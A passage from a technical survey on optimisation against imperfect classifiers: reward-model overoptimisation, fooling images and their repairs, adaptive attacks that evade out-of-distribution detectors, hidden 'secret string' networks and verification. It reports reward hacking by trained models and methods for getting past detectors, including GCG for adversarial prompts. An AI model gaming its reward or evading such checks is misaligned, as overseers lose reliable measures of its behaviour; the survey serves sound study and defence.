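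maximise the average of r(y) under π, subject to KL ≤ K

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y. The best solution multiplies each original probability by e^(r(y)/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ uses more of the budget.

An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the effect of the budget. A model can give three answers. A and B each have a probability of 49%, and their true qualities are 0.9 and 0.6. C has a probability of 2% and a true quality of 0.4, but it has a superficial feature that raises its reward. (In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for instance, a reward model had accidentally learned to give higher rewards to answers that contain an apology.) The rewards are 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C. The formula gives the following results for different budgets.

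| KL divergence | A | B | C | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.20 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.55 | 91% | 3% | 6% | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| 2.30 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 3.91 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, raising the reward also improves quality, because the reward correctly scores A above B and the model rarely gives C. Nearly all the early improvement comes from replacing B with A. After that, the reward can rise only if the model replaces A with C, so quality falls below its starting level.

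*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured this rise and fall in 2022. To avoid paying people for huge numbers of judgements, it let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human opinion as the "gold" standard. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its preferences, and the experiment then optimised against them in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

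best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and it takes about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak to lose the whole gain. The best-of-n formula came from tests with up to 1,000 answers and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

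Larger reward models and more preference data both gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping earlier, and did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence.

Methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge the answers and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. However, true quality doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly, so optimising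 against it does no harm. It also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality can improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the reward model's errors relate to the answers that optimisation favours.

### How large a budget the data support

The 2022 experiments did not yield a clear rule for how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for a simplified case. Each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, a prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers relevant, and people have compared M pairs. Then the average gain in true reward over the original model is at most

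σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The two terms inside the minimum come from separate limits. A model with a KL budget of K can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information is. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The best of N normally distributed values exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 ln N), so even someone who knew the true reward of every compared answer could gain no more than roughly σ√(2 ln(2pM)).

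The budget should therefore be about ln(pM). A smaller one wastes some of the preference data, and a larger one risks optimising against errors. Because of the logarithm, additional data helps little. If p is 0.01, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the data limit by only 20%, from 3.26σ to 3.90σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It held for both best-of-n and the e^(r(y)/λ) method, including when they added noise to the preferences. The theory is less realistic than this fit might suggest. It assumes that rewards are independent, so comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third, whereas a real reward model generalises to new answers, sometimes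 wrongly. The formula also predicts that quality levels off where real quality can decline. Because the gold reward model stands in for real quality, these experiments can't detect mistakes that it shares with the smaller models.

On questions with known answers, accuracy can start to fall early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model on legal questions with a reward that only partly tracked correctness. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while the number of correct answers on 84 held-out questions fell from 42 to 28. On a larger set of 320 questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

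Searches over prompts can go wrong in the same way. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, one change to a prompt raised a model's score from 23.1% to 80.0%. The score measured how well the model's explanations matched reference explanations. The change made the model copy the expected wording but did not make it more precise at identifying defects.

In robotics, *CriticHack* (2026) examined Robometer, a model that judges from video whether a robot has completed its task. Robometer distinguished successes from failures well overall, which hid a weakness in cases where the robot handled the wrong object. Optimising a robot's behaviour against Robometer's score could make both successes and wrong-object failures more common, so a rising success rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

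## Retraining, rejection and other repairs

### Retraining on the inputs that the search found

The obvious repair is to label the fooling inputs correctly and add them to the training data. Nguyen and colleagues did this by giving their networks one extra class for fooling images. They then evolved new images against the retrained network, added those to the extra class, and trained another network.

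Retraining on fooling images achieved very little on MNIST. The experiment used 15 networks trained in sequence, all but the first on data that included fooling images. The first network's median confidence in the evolved images was 99.99%. For the retrained networks, the median ranged from 72.5% to 99.97%, with no clear downward trend. It was 99.15% for the last network, whose training set was about a quarter fooling images. The retrained networks still classified real digits as accurately as before, so the failure of the repair did not show in their test scores.

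On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence in fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The extra class had 9,000 images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class, and without this imbalance retraining did not prevent fooling. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that evolved patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. The retrained network seems to have learned what CPPN pictures look like in general, because it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder into the extra class. That helps against the same search, but the network now rejects pictures in this style whether or not they show anything recognisable.

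Gupta and colleagues also added an extra class, with 10,000 training images, but they retrained only the final layer of each network, for ten passes through the data. They then repeated all three of their searches.

| Network | Search | Queries per class, before and after | Median confidence before | Median confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CPPN | 2,000 and 2,000 | 90.81% | 83.97% |
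| AlexNet | Direct | 50,000 and 50,000 | 99.91% | 99.72% |
| AlexNet | SPOOF | 50,000 and 150,000 | 96.85% | 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | CPPN | 2,000 and 2,000 | 51.62% | 60.05% |
| ResNet-50 | Direct | 50,000 and 50,000 | 79.51% | 2.60% |
| ResNet-50 | SPOOF | 50,000 and 150,000 | 98.02% | 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN | 2,000 and 2,000 | 79.48% | 75.42% |
| ViT-B/16 | Direct | 50,000 and 50,000 | 99.49% | 99.95% |
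| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | 50,000 and 150,000 | 99.61% | 99.99% |

The SPOOF rows show that retraining did not prevent near-certain fooling, but they don't show how much it slowed the climb. Gupta and colleagues raised the budget to 150,000 queries because confidence was still rising after 50,000. The original networks would probably have done worse with the larger budget too, since it would have left only 37% of the channel values untried instead of 72%.

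The two papers' results on whether retraining works on ImageNet seem to conflict. The fairest comparison is AlexNet with CPPN patterns, where the search settings and the number of fooling images were similar. Median confidence fell by 76 points when Nguyen and colleagues trained the whole network for about 90 passes through the data, but by 7 points when Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer. If none of the features from the earlier layers distinguishes an evolved pattern from a photograph, reweighting them in the final layer won't help, just as no choice of weights could fix the two-letter classifier.

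ResNet-50's features apparently contained information that separates dense noise from photographs, which would explain the fall to 2.60%. But retraining ResNet-50 did nothing to stop CPPN patterns or nearly black canvases, so a large fall for one search is weak evidence of protection against others. The same caution applies to the good result of Nguyen and colleagues, who tested their retrained ImageNet network with the same CPPN search that had produced the images in its extra class.

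The Avida estimates suggest why retraining often works poorly. If a network accepts about 3 billion non-replicators and the search finds 10,000 of them, retraining uses only one in 300,000, so the repair depends on how well the network generalises from those few. Which negatives the developers choose may matter more than how many they use, and they could use near-misses instead of the strings the search found.

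### Training for low confidence away from the data

Hein and colleagues proposed training networks to be unsure about noise, without waiting for a search to find the bad inputs. Their simpler method, confidence-enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), minimises

average of −ln p_y(x) over training images + λ × average of ln(max_k p_k(z)) over noise images

where p_y(x) is the confidence in the correct label y of a training image x, and max_k p_k(z) is the highest confidence that the network gives any class on a noise image z. With K classes, the second part is lowest when every class gets 1/K. They set λ to 1, so half of each training batch was noise. They made the noise by drawing random pixels or shuffling the pixels of training images, and then blurring the result.

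The stronger method, adversarial confidence-enhanced training (ACET), replaces each noise image with the worst image near it:

max over u of ln(max_k p_k(u)), where no pixel value of u differs from z by more than 0.3

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so this is a large neighbourhood. Training approximates the maximum with 40 gradient steps. Hein and colleagues used 200 steps for the final test and called the resulting images adversarial noise.

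| Training data | Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Noise | 46.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| MNIST | Adversarial noise | 100.0% | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Noise | 72.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Adversarial noise | 100.0% | 94.6% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
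| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 61.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 1.3% |

The figures are mean confidences in the top class, and the lowest possible value is 10%, or 1% for CIFAR-100. CEDA's figures for noise look perfect, but on three of the four datasets a search starting from that noise still reached a mean confidence of about 95% or more. ACET resisted the search. Neither method raised the test error by more than 0.8 percentage points.

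ACET protects best against the kind of image used in its training. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on CIFAR-100 pictures, which show other kinds of object, was 76% with or without ACET. When Hein and colleagues repeated their experiment of multiplying noise images and clipping them to the permitted range, the CIFAR-10 network trained with ACET still gave over 95% confidence to 3.4% of the clipped images, and the SVHN network did so for 50.2%.

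In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) later reported a bigger weakness. They retrained ACET with photographs in place of noise and attacked it in several ways. They measured the AUC, the probability that a random image from the task gets higher confidence than a random foreign one, so 50% is chance. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 99.3% against house numbers. This fell to 4.6% when the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.01, so the altered house numbers nearly always got higher confidence than real CIFAR-10 pictures.

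This training can make the network's confidence completely flat around foreign images. The gradient there is exactly zero, so a gradient search stops even though a confident region may be nearby. Meinke and colleagues therefore started from many points and added the Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. A greedy climb could also stall where the confidence is flat.

### Provable limits on confidence

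Because a failed search may simply have been too weak, some researchers prove an upper bound on the confidence instead. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combined a classifier with two density models, one for images from the task and one for unrelated images. Let r be the first density divided by the second. If both sources are equally common and there are M classes, the confidence in any class is at most

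(r + 1/M) / (r + 1)

With ten classes, r = 0.01 limits the confidence to 0.109, and a confidence of 0.99 requires r to be at least 89. Each density model is a sum of 100 bell-shaped curves, and training keeps the curves for unrelated images wider than the others. Far from all the data, the wider curves dominate, so r approaches 0 and the confidence approaches 1/M. The theorem about ReLU networks therefore does not apply to the combined system, even though its classifier is a ReLU network.

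The same formula gives a bound for a whole region around an image. For each of 200 noise images, Meinke and Hein found the largest region where their ten-class systems could not exceed 11% confidence. In every one of those regions, a gradient search found an input to which ordinary networks gave higher confidence than to the median real image. Meinke and Hein's method raised the error rate slightly on CIFAR-10, from 5.6% to 5.8%, and more on CIFAR-100, from 23.3% to 25.9%.

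Such simple density models give no useful bound near realistic pictures. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, addressed this with interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each unit in the network can take. For example, if a and b both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, a unit that computes 2a − b must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Repeating this through every layer gives an upper bound on the final confidence for all images within a set distance of a given one. Training then pushes that bound down on a large collection of unrelated pictures.

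In one example, the method guarantees that a CIFAR-10 network gives a photograph of a chimpanzee less than 22.7% confidence in any class, even if every pixel value changes by up to 0.01. A digit classifier trained this way had a mean confidence of 27.1% on handwritten letters, which it had never seen, while an ordinary network's was 91.5%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy, with 90.1% on CIFAR-10 both with and without the bound. But the bounds are tight only for fairly shallow networks, so the ordinary network in that comparison was weak. When Meinke and colleagues retrained the method with other data, it was about 87% accurate, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary ResNet-18.

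Meinke and colleagues avoided this cost by bounding only a small second network, which estimates the probability q that an image belongs to the task at all. The final confidence in a class is

q × (the classifier's confidence) + (1 − q) / K

so an upper bound on q limits the confidence, whatever the main classifier does. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%. The guarantee itself is modest, though. For house numbers, the AUC was 98.3% without an attack, but the proof guarantees only 53.3% if each pixel value can change by up to 0.01.

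A guarantee for such a small neighbourhood hardly restricts a climb from a blank canvas. SPOOF replaces a channel value of 0 with a random number between 0 and 1, so about 99% of its first proposals would fall outside a limit of 0.01. Nobody seems to have published an unrestricted climb against these networks. Running the classifier on every string would give a complete guarantee for nine-letter programs, but running it on every possible picture is impossible.

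Recent successors mostly prove something about detection. Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, let a classifier abstain when an image's internal features are too far from those of training images in the predicted class. With a chosen probability, an adversarial example that gets past this test must have changed the original image by at least

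(D_between − D_within) / L

Here D_between is a lower limit on the feature distance between images of different classes, D_within is the largest distance that the test accepts, and L is the largest factor by which the network can stretch a distance. The guarantee is useful only if the classes are far enough apart to make the numerator positive, which Atienza and colleagues acknowledge is an open question for any given network. The guarantee also assumes that the input began as a training image, which a fooling input did not. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) likewise covers altered real inputs. It proves that its detector rejects every adversarial example within a set budget, though the detector also raises some false alarms.

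A detector can also stop being useful while its guarantee still holds. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) certifies a limit on how often a detector rejects ordinary inputs. In its stress test, an attacker moved each outlier's features part of the way towards those of the nearest ordinary input. The limit held at every distance tested, but the share of outliers caught fell from 61.5% to 21.6% at a quarter of the way and to 0.4% at three quarters.

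*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) considers a guarantee for vision-language models that no permitted change to the input moves the reported confidence by more than γ. A correct answer that led a wrong one by more than 2γ would then stay ahead, because the first could fall by at most γ and the second could rise by at most γ. The paper concludes that no way of reading out the models' confidence meets this guarantee at a useful γ, although other kinds of defence remain possible.

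### Refusing to answer

Rejecting inputs with low confidence doesn't catch the images this search produces, because the search stops only when the confidence is high. An "unknown" class, which Scharf suggested for life detection, is more promising, but the classifier needs examples of it. The retraining experiments added such a class, with fooling images as its examples, and it failed whenever the search found images of another kind. Hein and colleagues add that a reject option does not prevent high confidence far from the training data, because one of the original classes can still score highest there.

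Outlier exposure trains the network to spread its confidence evenly across the classes when shown pictures from a large, varied collection unrelated to its task. It works well on unaltered pictures. In tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way had an AUC of 97.6% for telling CIFAR-10 pictures from house numbers. The AUC fell to 3.7% when a search could change each pixel value in the house-number pictures by up to 0.01.

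Density models are meant to measure directly how unusual an input is. Nguyen and colleagues could not test them on fooling images, because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to ImageNet. More powerful models arrived later, but they sometimes assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Meinke and Hein report this problem in three major families of generative model, so they used simple bell-shaped curves instead.

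A generative model can assign a much higher density to a blank canvas than to the pictures it typically generates. Suppose a model describes a picture as 3,072 independent values, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The log-density of a picture is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared values. That sum is about 3,072 for a typical picture and 0 for a uniform canvas of zeros. The canvas therefore has a density about e^1536 times higher, although the model would practically never generate one. Real generative models are more complicated, but a rule that rejects only low densities could let a nearly blank canvas through. If the rule also rejected suspiciously high densities, the search would have to find inputs with densities in the normal range.

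In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) tried to make existing detectors harder to fool. Their method, ROSS, adds random noise to 25 copies of the input and takes the median of the detector's scores. If that median is high, it also gives a bonus for scores that vary little between copies, because scores on foreign images tend to be less stable. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network by altering foreign images so that they looked familiar. When each pixel could change by up to 8 on a scale of 255, ROSS raised the AUC from 3.76% for plain confidence to 52.65%, which is only about chance level. With the threshold set to accept 95% of real images, the detector also accepted about 90% of the altered foreign ones. The attack followed the gradient of the original score, so one that targeted ROSS might do better.

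### Averaging several networks

Separately trained networks make partly different mistakes, so an image that fools one may not fool the others. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by evolving CPPN patterns to maximize the average confidence of three ImageNet networks: AlexNet, its close relative CaffeNet, and GoogLeNet. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image with an average confidence of at least 90%. An average that high requires at least 70% confidence from every network, so each of those images must have fooled all three. The median over all classes was 65.2%, compared with 88.1% for AlexNet alone after 5,000 generations, so the ensemble made fooling somewhat harder.

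Meinke and Hein also tested their search around noise images on ensembles of five networks, each trained on adversarial examples. The search fooled the ensembles 100% of the time on all five datasets.

These results are consistent with the finding that scattered dots made for one version of CLIP almost never work on another. In that experiment, the search queried only one model, so it kept changes regardless of whether they also worked on the second. A search that queries the ensemble's average keeps changes that raise that average. An ensemble may therefore catch fooling inputs made for one of its members but offer much less protection against a search on the ensemble itself.

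### Testing with a search that knows about the repair

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence being tested. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests a detector that checks whether a classifier's decision stays the same under small changes to the image. Against attacks that changed pixels by up to 4 on a scale of 255, the detector separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUC of 80% if the attack was not adapted to it. When the attack also rewarded stable decisions, the AUC fell to 9%, because the attacked images had become more stable than the clean ones. The detector still had some value, since the attack changed the label less often when it also optimised for stability.

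An adaptive test can still be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the defence papers included adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got around every defence and greatly reduced its reported accuracy. Their attacks were usually simpler than the original ones and needed no new techniques. They often succeeded by optimising a better score or by attacking the one component a complicated defence depended on.

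No single attack worked on all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this kind of testing. They also found that searches using only the classifier's scores sometimes worked where gradients were hard to use. One defence, for instance, deliberately destroys useful gradients by keeping only the largest outputs in each layer and setting the rest to zero. The thirteen were defences against adversarial examples, but the same reasoning applies to fooling inputs.

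For greedy hill-climbing, an adaptive test means climbing on the whole repaired system. Suppose a detector accepts an input only if its score d is positive, and the aim is a logit margin m above 4.6, which is a confidence of 0.99. The climb could accept a change only if it raises

min(m − 4.6, d)

This score is positive exactly when the classifier is confident and the detector accepts the input. A change that improves only the larger of the two numbers doesn't affect the score, so the climb may get stuck. The experimenter should therefore also try accepting changes that leave the score the same, or using a weighted sum. If the detector returns only "accept" or "reject", the climb gets even less guidance, and its failure would be weaker evidence that the repair works.

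Tramèr and colleagues also describe a way to evade many detectors, which is relevant to the method of Atienza and colleagues. The attacker picks a real image of the target class and changes another input until its features in some inner layer match those of the real image. A test based on distance in that layer would then classify the input as an ordinary member of the class. The attack could in principle start from a blank canvas.

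### Checking the property itself

All these repairs are meant to make the classifier's output more trustworthy. An independent check avoids the problem because it doesn't use that output as evidence. In Avida, the check is to run the program. Judging by the enumeration, one machine can run about 700 programs per second, so it could check all 1,560 final strings in about two seconds. The check would reject every string the reference network misclassified, however confident the network was.

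A less exact check may not be enough when the target property is rare. If the network accepts 80,000 non-replicators for every replicator, a second test that wrongly passes 1% of the non-replicators leaves 800 for every replicator. This calculation assumes that the second test's errors are unrelated to the first's, which is doubtful if the second test is another classifier trained on similar data, like the control classifiers for molecules.

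Letting the search query the check does no harm if the check is exact, because an input can pass only by having the property. If the check is another model, a search that climbs on both scores will move towards inputs that fool both, as it did with the ensembles. An imperfect check should therefore be used only after the search has finished. Even then, an experimenter who keeps restarting the search until something passes is starting to optimise against the check.

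## What it shows when the climb fails

A failed climb usually doesn't show whether the classifier has no high-confidence inputs or the search missed them. The search may stop at a local optimum, wander across a flat region or run out of queries even though a high-confidence input exists elsewhere.

Random sampling is easier to interpret. If none of N random inputs gets high confidence, we can be 95% sure that fewer than about 3/N of all inputs would. A failed climb doesn't give such a bound, because its queries are concentrated along a few paths. Even with random sampling, the bound is weak in a large space. If 5.4 million random strings of 28 bits produced no hit, there could still be about 150 high-confidence strings among the 268 million possible ones.

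### Sixteen secret strings

To measure how much a search misses, an experimenter needs a classifier whose high-confidence inputs are already known. An experiment posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2026 created such classifiers by training small neural networks to recognise 16 secret binary strings. The networks had one, two or three hidden layers and used four different activation functions, but all had the same total number of weights.

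The researchers trained the networks in two ways. With random negatives, half of each training batch was secrets and the other half was random strings. With hard negatives, half was again random strings, but the other half was secrets with each bit flipped with a small probability. A string with any changed bits was normally a near-miss, and its label was negative.

To check that the networks had learned the secrets, the researchers then ran them on every possible string and counted the non-secret strings that scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring secret. Networks trained with random negatives had at most five such strings on average. The two- and three-layer networks trained on hard negatives had none, so they ranked all 16 secrets above every other string.

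The searches included hill-climbing one bit at a time from random starts, and a version that also tried two-bit changes to escape local optima. Two other methods used gradients. One treated the bits as continuous numbers, followed the gradient, rounded the result to bits and climbed from there. The other was GCG, a method for finding prompts that make language models misbehave. It uses gradients to choose promising changes, then tests them. For some networks, the researchers also read candidate strings directly from the weights and climbed from those. The budget was roughly 5.4 million queries, about 2% of the computation needed to run a network on all 2^28 inputs.

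The table shows how many of the 16 secrets the best method found.

| Activation function | Random negatives, 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | Hard negatives, 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 16 | 4.25 | 2 |
| Squared ReLU | 16 | 16 | 14.5 | 16 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Bilinear | 14.75 | 14.75 | 12 | 12.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| SwiGLU | 16 | 13.75 | 9.5 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

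The best method found at least 9.5 secrets at every depth with random negatives, but only 0.25 to 4.25 in the deeper networks with hard negatives. The figures are all multiples of 0.25, so they are presumably averages over four networks, and 0.25 would mean one secret out of 64. Random sampling with the same budget would find 2% of the secrets, or about 1.3 out of 64, so the worst results are no better than chance.

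That comparison depends on the length of the strings, which the post gives inconsistently. It refers to strings of 34 bits or more when describing the networks, but to 2^28 inputs when giving its budget. Its estimate that random sampling would find about 0.3 of the 16 secrets only makes sense for 28 bits. With 34 bits, the same number of queries would find about 0.005, and a recovery of 0.5 would be 100 times better than chance. The post also contradicts itself about false positives, attributing both "at most about five" and "none, with one exception" to the networks trained on random negatives. Its tables show that the second description applies to the networks trained on hard negatives.

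### How near-misses hide a secret

A random 28-bit string differs from any given secret in 14 bits on average, and only about one in 4,600 is within three bits of any of the 16 secrets, so training on random negatives rarely penalises a network for giving a near-miss a high score. The logit can therefore rise gradually as more bits match a secret, and a climb can follow that rise. If every matching bit raised the logit, trying each of the 28 bits once would reach the secret.

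Training on hard negatives lowers the logit on strings a few bits away from a secret while keeping it high on the secret itself. This removes both the false positives around the secret and the slope leading to it. In the extreme case, every string except the secrets gets the same score, so trying all 406 one- and two-bit changes to a string is no better than trying 406 random strings.

Hill-climbing still recovered most of the secrets from networks with one hidden layer. A plausible reason is that each hidden unit responds to a weighted sum of the bits, so its response tends to grow as more bits match. A deeper network can more easily suppress that response until nearly all the bits match.

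The most successful searches were the climb with two-bit changes, which can find pairs of flips that help only together, and the climb that started from strings read from the weights. GCG and the gradient method that rounded its result were consistently weaker. This fits the problem described earlier for text, where a gradient can miss the effect of replacing a whole symbol. Access to gradients therefore doesn't make a failed search much more informative.

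The weights can still contain information that these searches don't use. In a further test on three-layer networks with 64-bit secrets, which are too long to guess at random, no method recovered most of the 16 secrets. Most searches recovered almost none, but reading strings from the weights recovered 1.51 on average. A transformer trained on thousands of such networks to predict the secrets from the weights recovered 1.82 with its best 16 guesses and 3.28 with its best 1,024.

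Errors can be hidden in a similar way when the inputs are continuous. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained each of 26 small networks to mislabel ten chosen points but to classify altered inputs around them correctly, which is close to using hard negatives. Of the 260 planted errors, 206 survived both a gradient attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and a second set of attacks.

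However, those errors did not need high confidence, since training only required the wrong class's logit to lead by 0.01 (50.25% confidence). Zhou and colleagues found that much larger leads made the errors easier to find. A high peak in the score must have a wide base or very steep sides when inputs are continuous, but with bit strings the score can drop all the way in a single step, so a high-confidence input may be easier to hide.

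### The opposite of the Avida result

In Avida, every climb on the reference network reached near-certainty, but none of the strings found were replicators. In the secret-string networks, the highest-scoring strings are real, but the climb often fails to find them.

The networks also had different tasks. A network can memorise 16 arbitrary strings and reject everything else. The Avida network had to recognise replicators it had never seen, so it had to accept many strings outside its training set, and it had only about 29,000 random negatives from which to learn what to reject.

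An obvious fix to try in Avida would be to train the classifier on hard negatives, such as replicators that have lost their only x. The complete list of replicators already gives the correct label for every near-miss. Nobody seems to have published this test.

If a climb then failed against the retrained network, retraining might have removed the false positives, or only the slopes leading to them. Random sampling could help distinguish these, because it doesn't need a slope. On the earlier estimate, the original network would wrongly accept about 550 of a million random strings, so a much smaller number for the retrained network would be good evidence of a real improvement. The same ambiguity applies to the random forest's apparent resistance and to repaired image classifiers that withstand a search.

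### Why no search is certain to work

Better searches may find more of the secrets, but probably no efficient search works on every network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proved that even approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network within any constant factor is NP-hard. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a large family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) had already shown that proving an upper limit on the output is hard in the same sense, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

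A construction by Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts with a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause is a standard NP-hard problem. The network has an input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and each clause adds this amount to its output:

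(2/3) × [ReLU(a − 1/2) + ReLU(b − 1/2) + ReLU(c − 1/2)] − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − 1/3)

Here a, b and c are each 1 if that part of the clause is true and 0 if it is false. If k parts are true, the first term is k/3. The second term subtracts (k − 1)/3 if k is at least 1, and nothing if k is 0. A satisfied clause therefore adds 1/3, and an unsatisfied one adds 0. Soltanalian proved that inputs between 0 and 1 can't produce a higher output than the best choice of true and false values. With m clauses, the output can reach m/3 only if some choice satisfies them all, so a method that always found the maximum would also solve the logical problem.

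Soltanalian proved, under a standard assumption, that adding a small amount of random noise to every weight doesn't make all such networks easy, so precisely arranged weights aren't the only reason they can be hard. These are worst-case results, and they don't imply that typical trained networks are hard. The secret-string experiment is more relevant to typical networks because it used ordinary training and still produced networks on which the searches failed.

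### Proving that no such input exists

For small networks, exact verification can replace the search. A verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output. It either proves that the condition holds for every input in the range or returns an input that violates it.

Many verifiers combine upper bounds like those in the previous section with repeated splitting. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a simple upper bound on the sum is 2, although the true maximum is 1. If the verifier splits the range at 0, one term is always 0 in each half, and the bound falls to 1. Larger networks can need an enormous number of splits.

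*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well current verifiers do. One task used 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. Three verifiers answered all 186 questions about whether these networks met a given condition, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved that the condition held in 139 cases and found a violation in the other 47. When researchers first posed these questions, some runs took days and others never finished.

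Verifiers can solve some problems that look hard, even though verification is hard in the worst case. Another task in the competition used networks built from 100 random logical formulas with up to 100 variables, much as in Soltanalian's construction, and four verifiers solved them all. A verifier might therefore succeed on secret-string networks that are too large to test exhaustively, though trained weights could be harder to analyse than these constructed ones.

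Image classifiers are harder to verify. In a set of 60 questions about altered photographs, most of them chosen to be hard, the best verifier answered only 38 within the time limit. Those questions allowed each pixel value to change by at most 8 on a scale of 255, far less than a climb from a blank canvas can change it.

Mixed-integer programming, a related method, can search for the global maximum and, if it runs to completion, prove that no better input exists. *P-split formulations* (2022) uses it to look for inputs with limited total brightness that maximise a digit's score in MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 50 or 75 units. This is similar to looking for the best sparse fooling image.

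Verifiers can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues used their planted errors to test four verifiers, and three of them claimed to prove that some of the faulty networks were correct. Two of these three shared code that mishandled a kind of pooling layer. On the 60 questions in the 2026 competition's version of the test, α,β-CROWN found 45 violations and proved 14 conditions, but lost points on the remaining question. A claimed proof needs more careful checking than a violation, which is easy to confirm by running the network on the input.

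### Estimating how common such inputs are

Sometimes it is enough to know how common high-confidence inputs are, without finding one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem low probability estimation. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of SHA-256, a cryptographic function with 2^256 possible outputs. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is practically impossible, but because the outputs behave like random numbers, it is easy to estimate that a random input produces it with probability 2^−256.

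Wu and Hilton tested two approaches on small language models. The first, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the rare output more likely than the original distribution p does. It then weights each successful input x by p(x)/q(x) to correct for the change in distribution. If the search finds no successful inputs, the estimate is 0.

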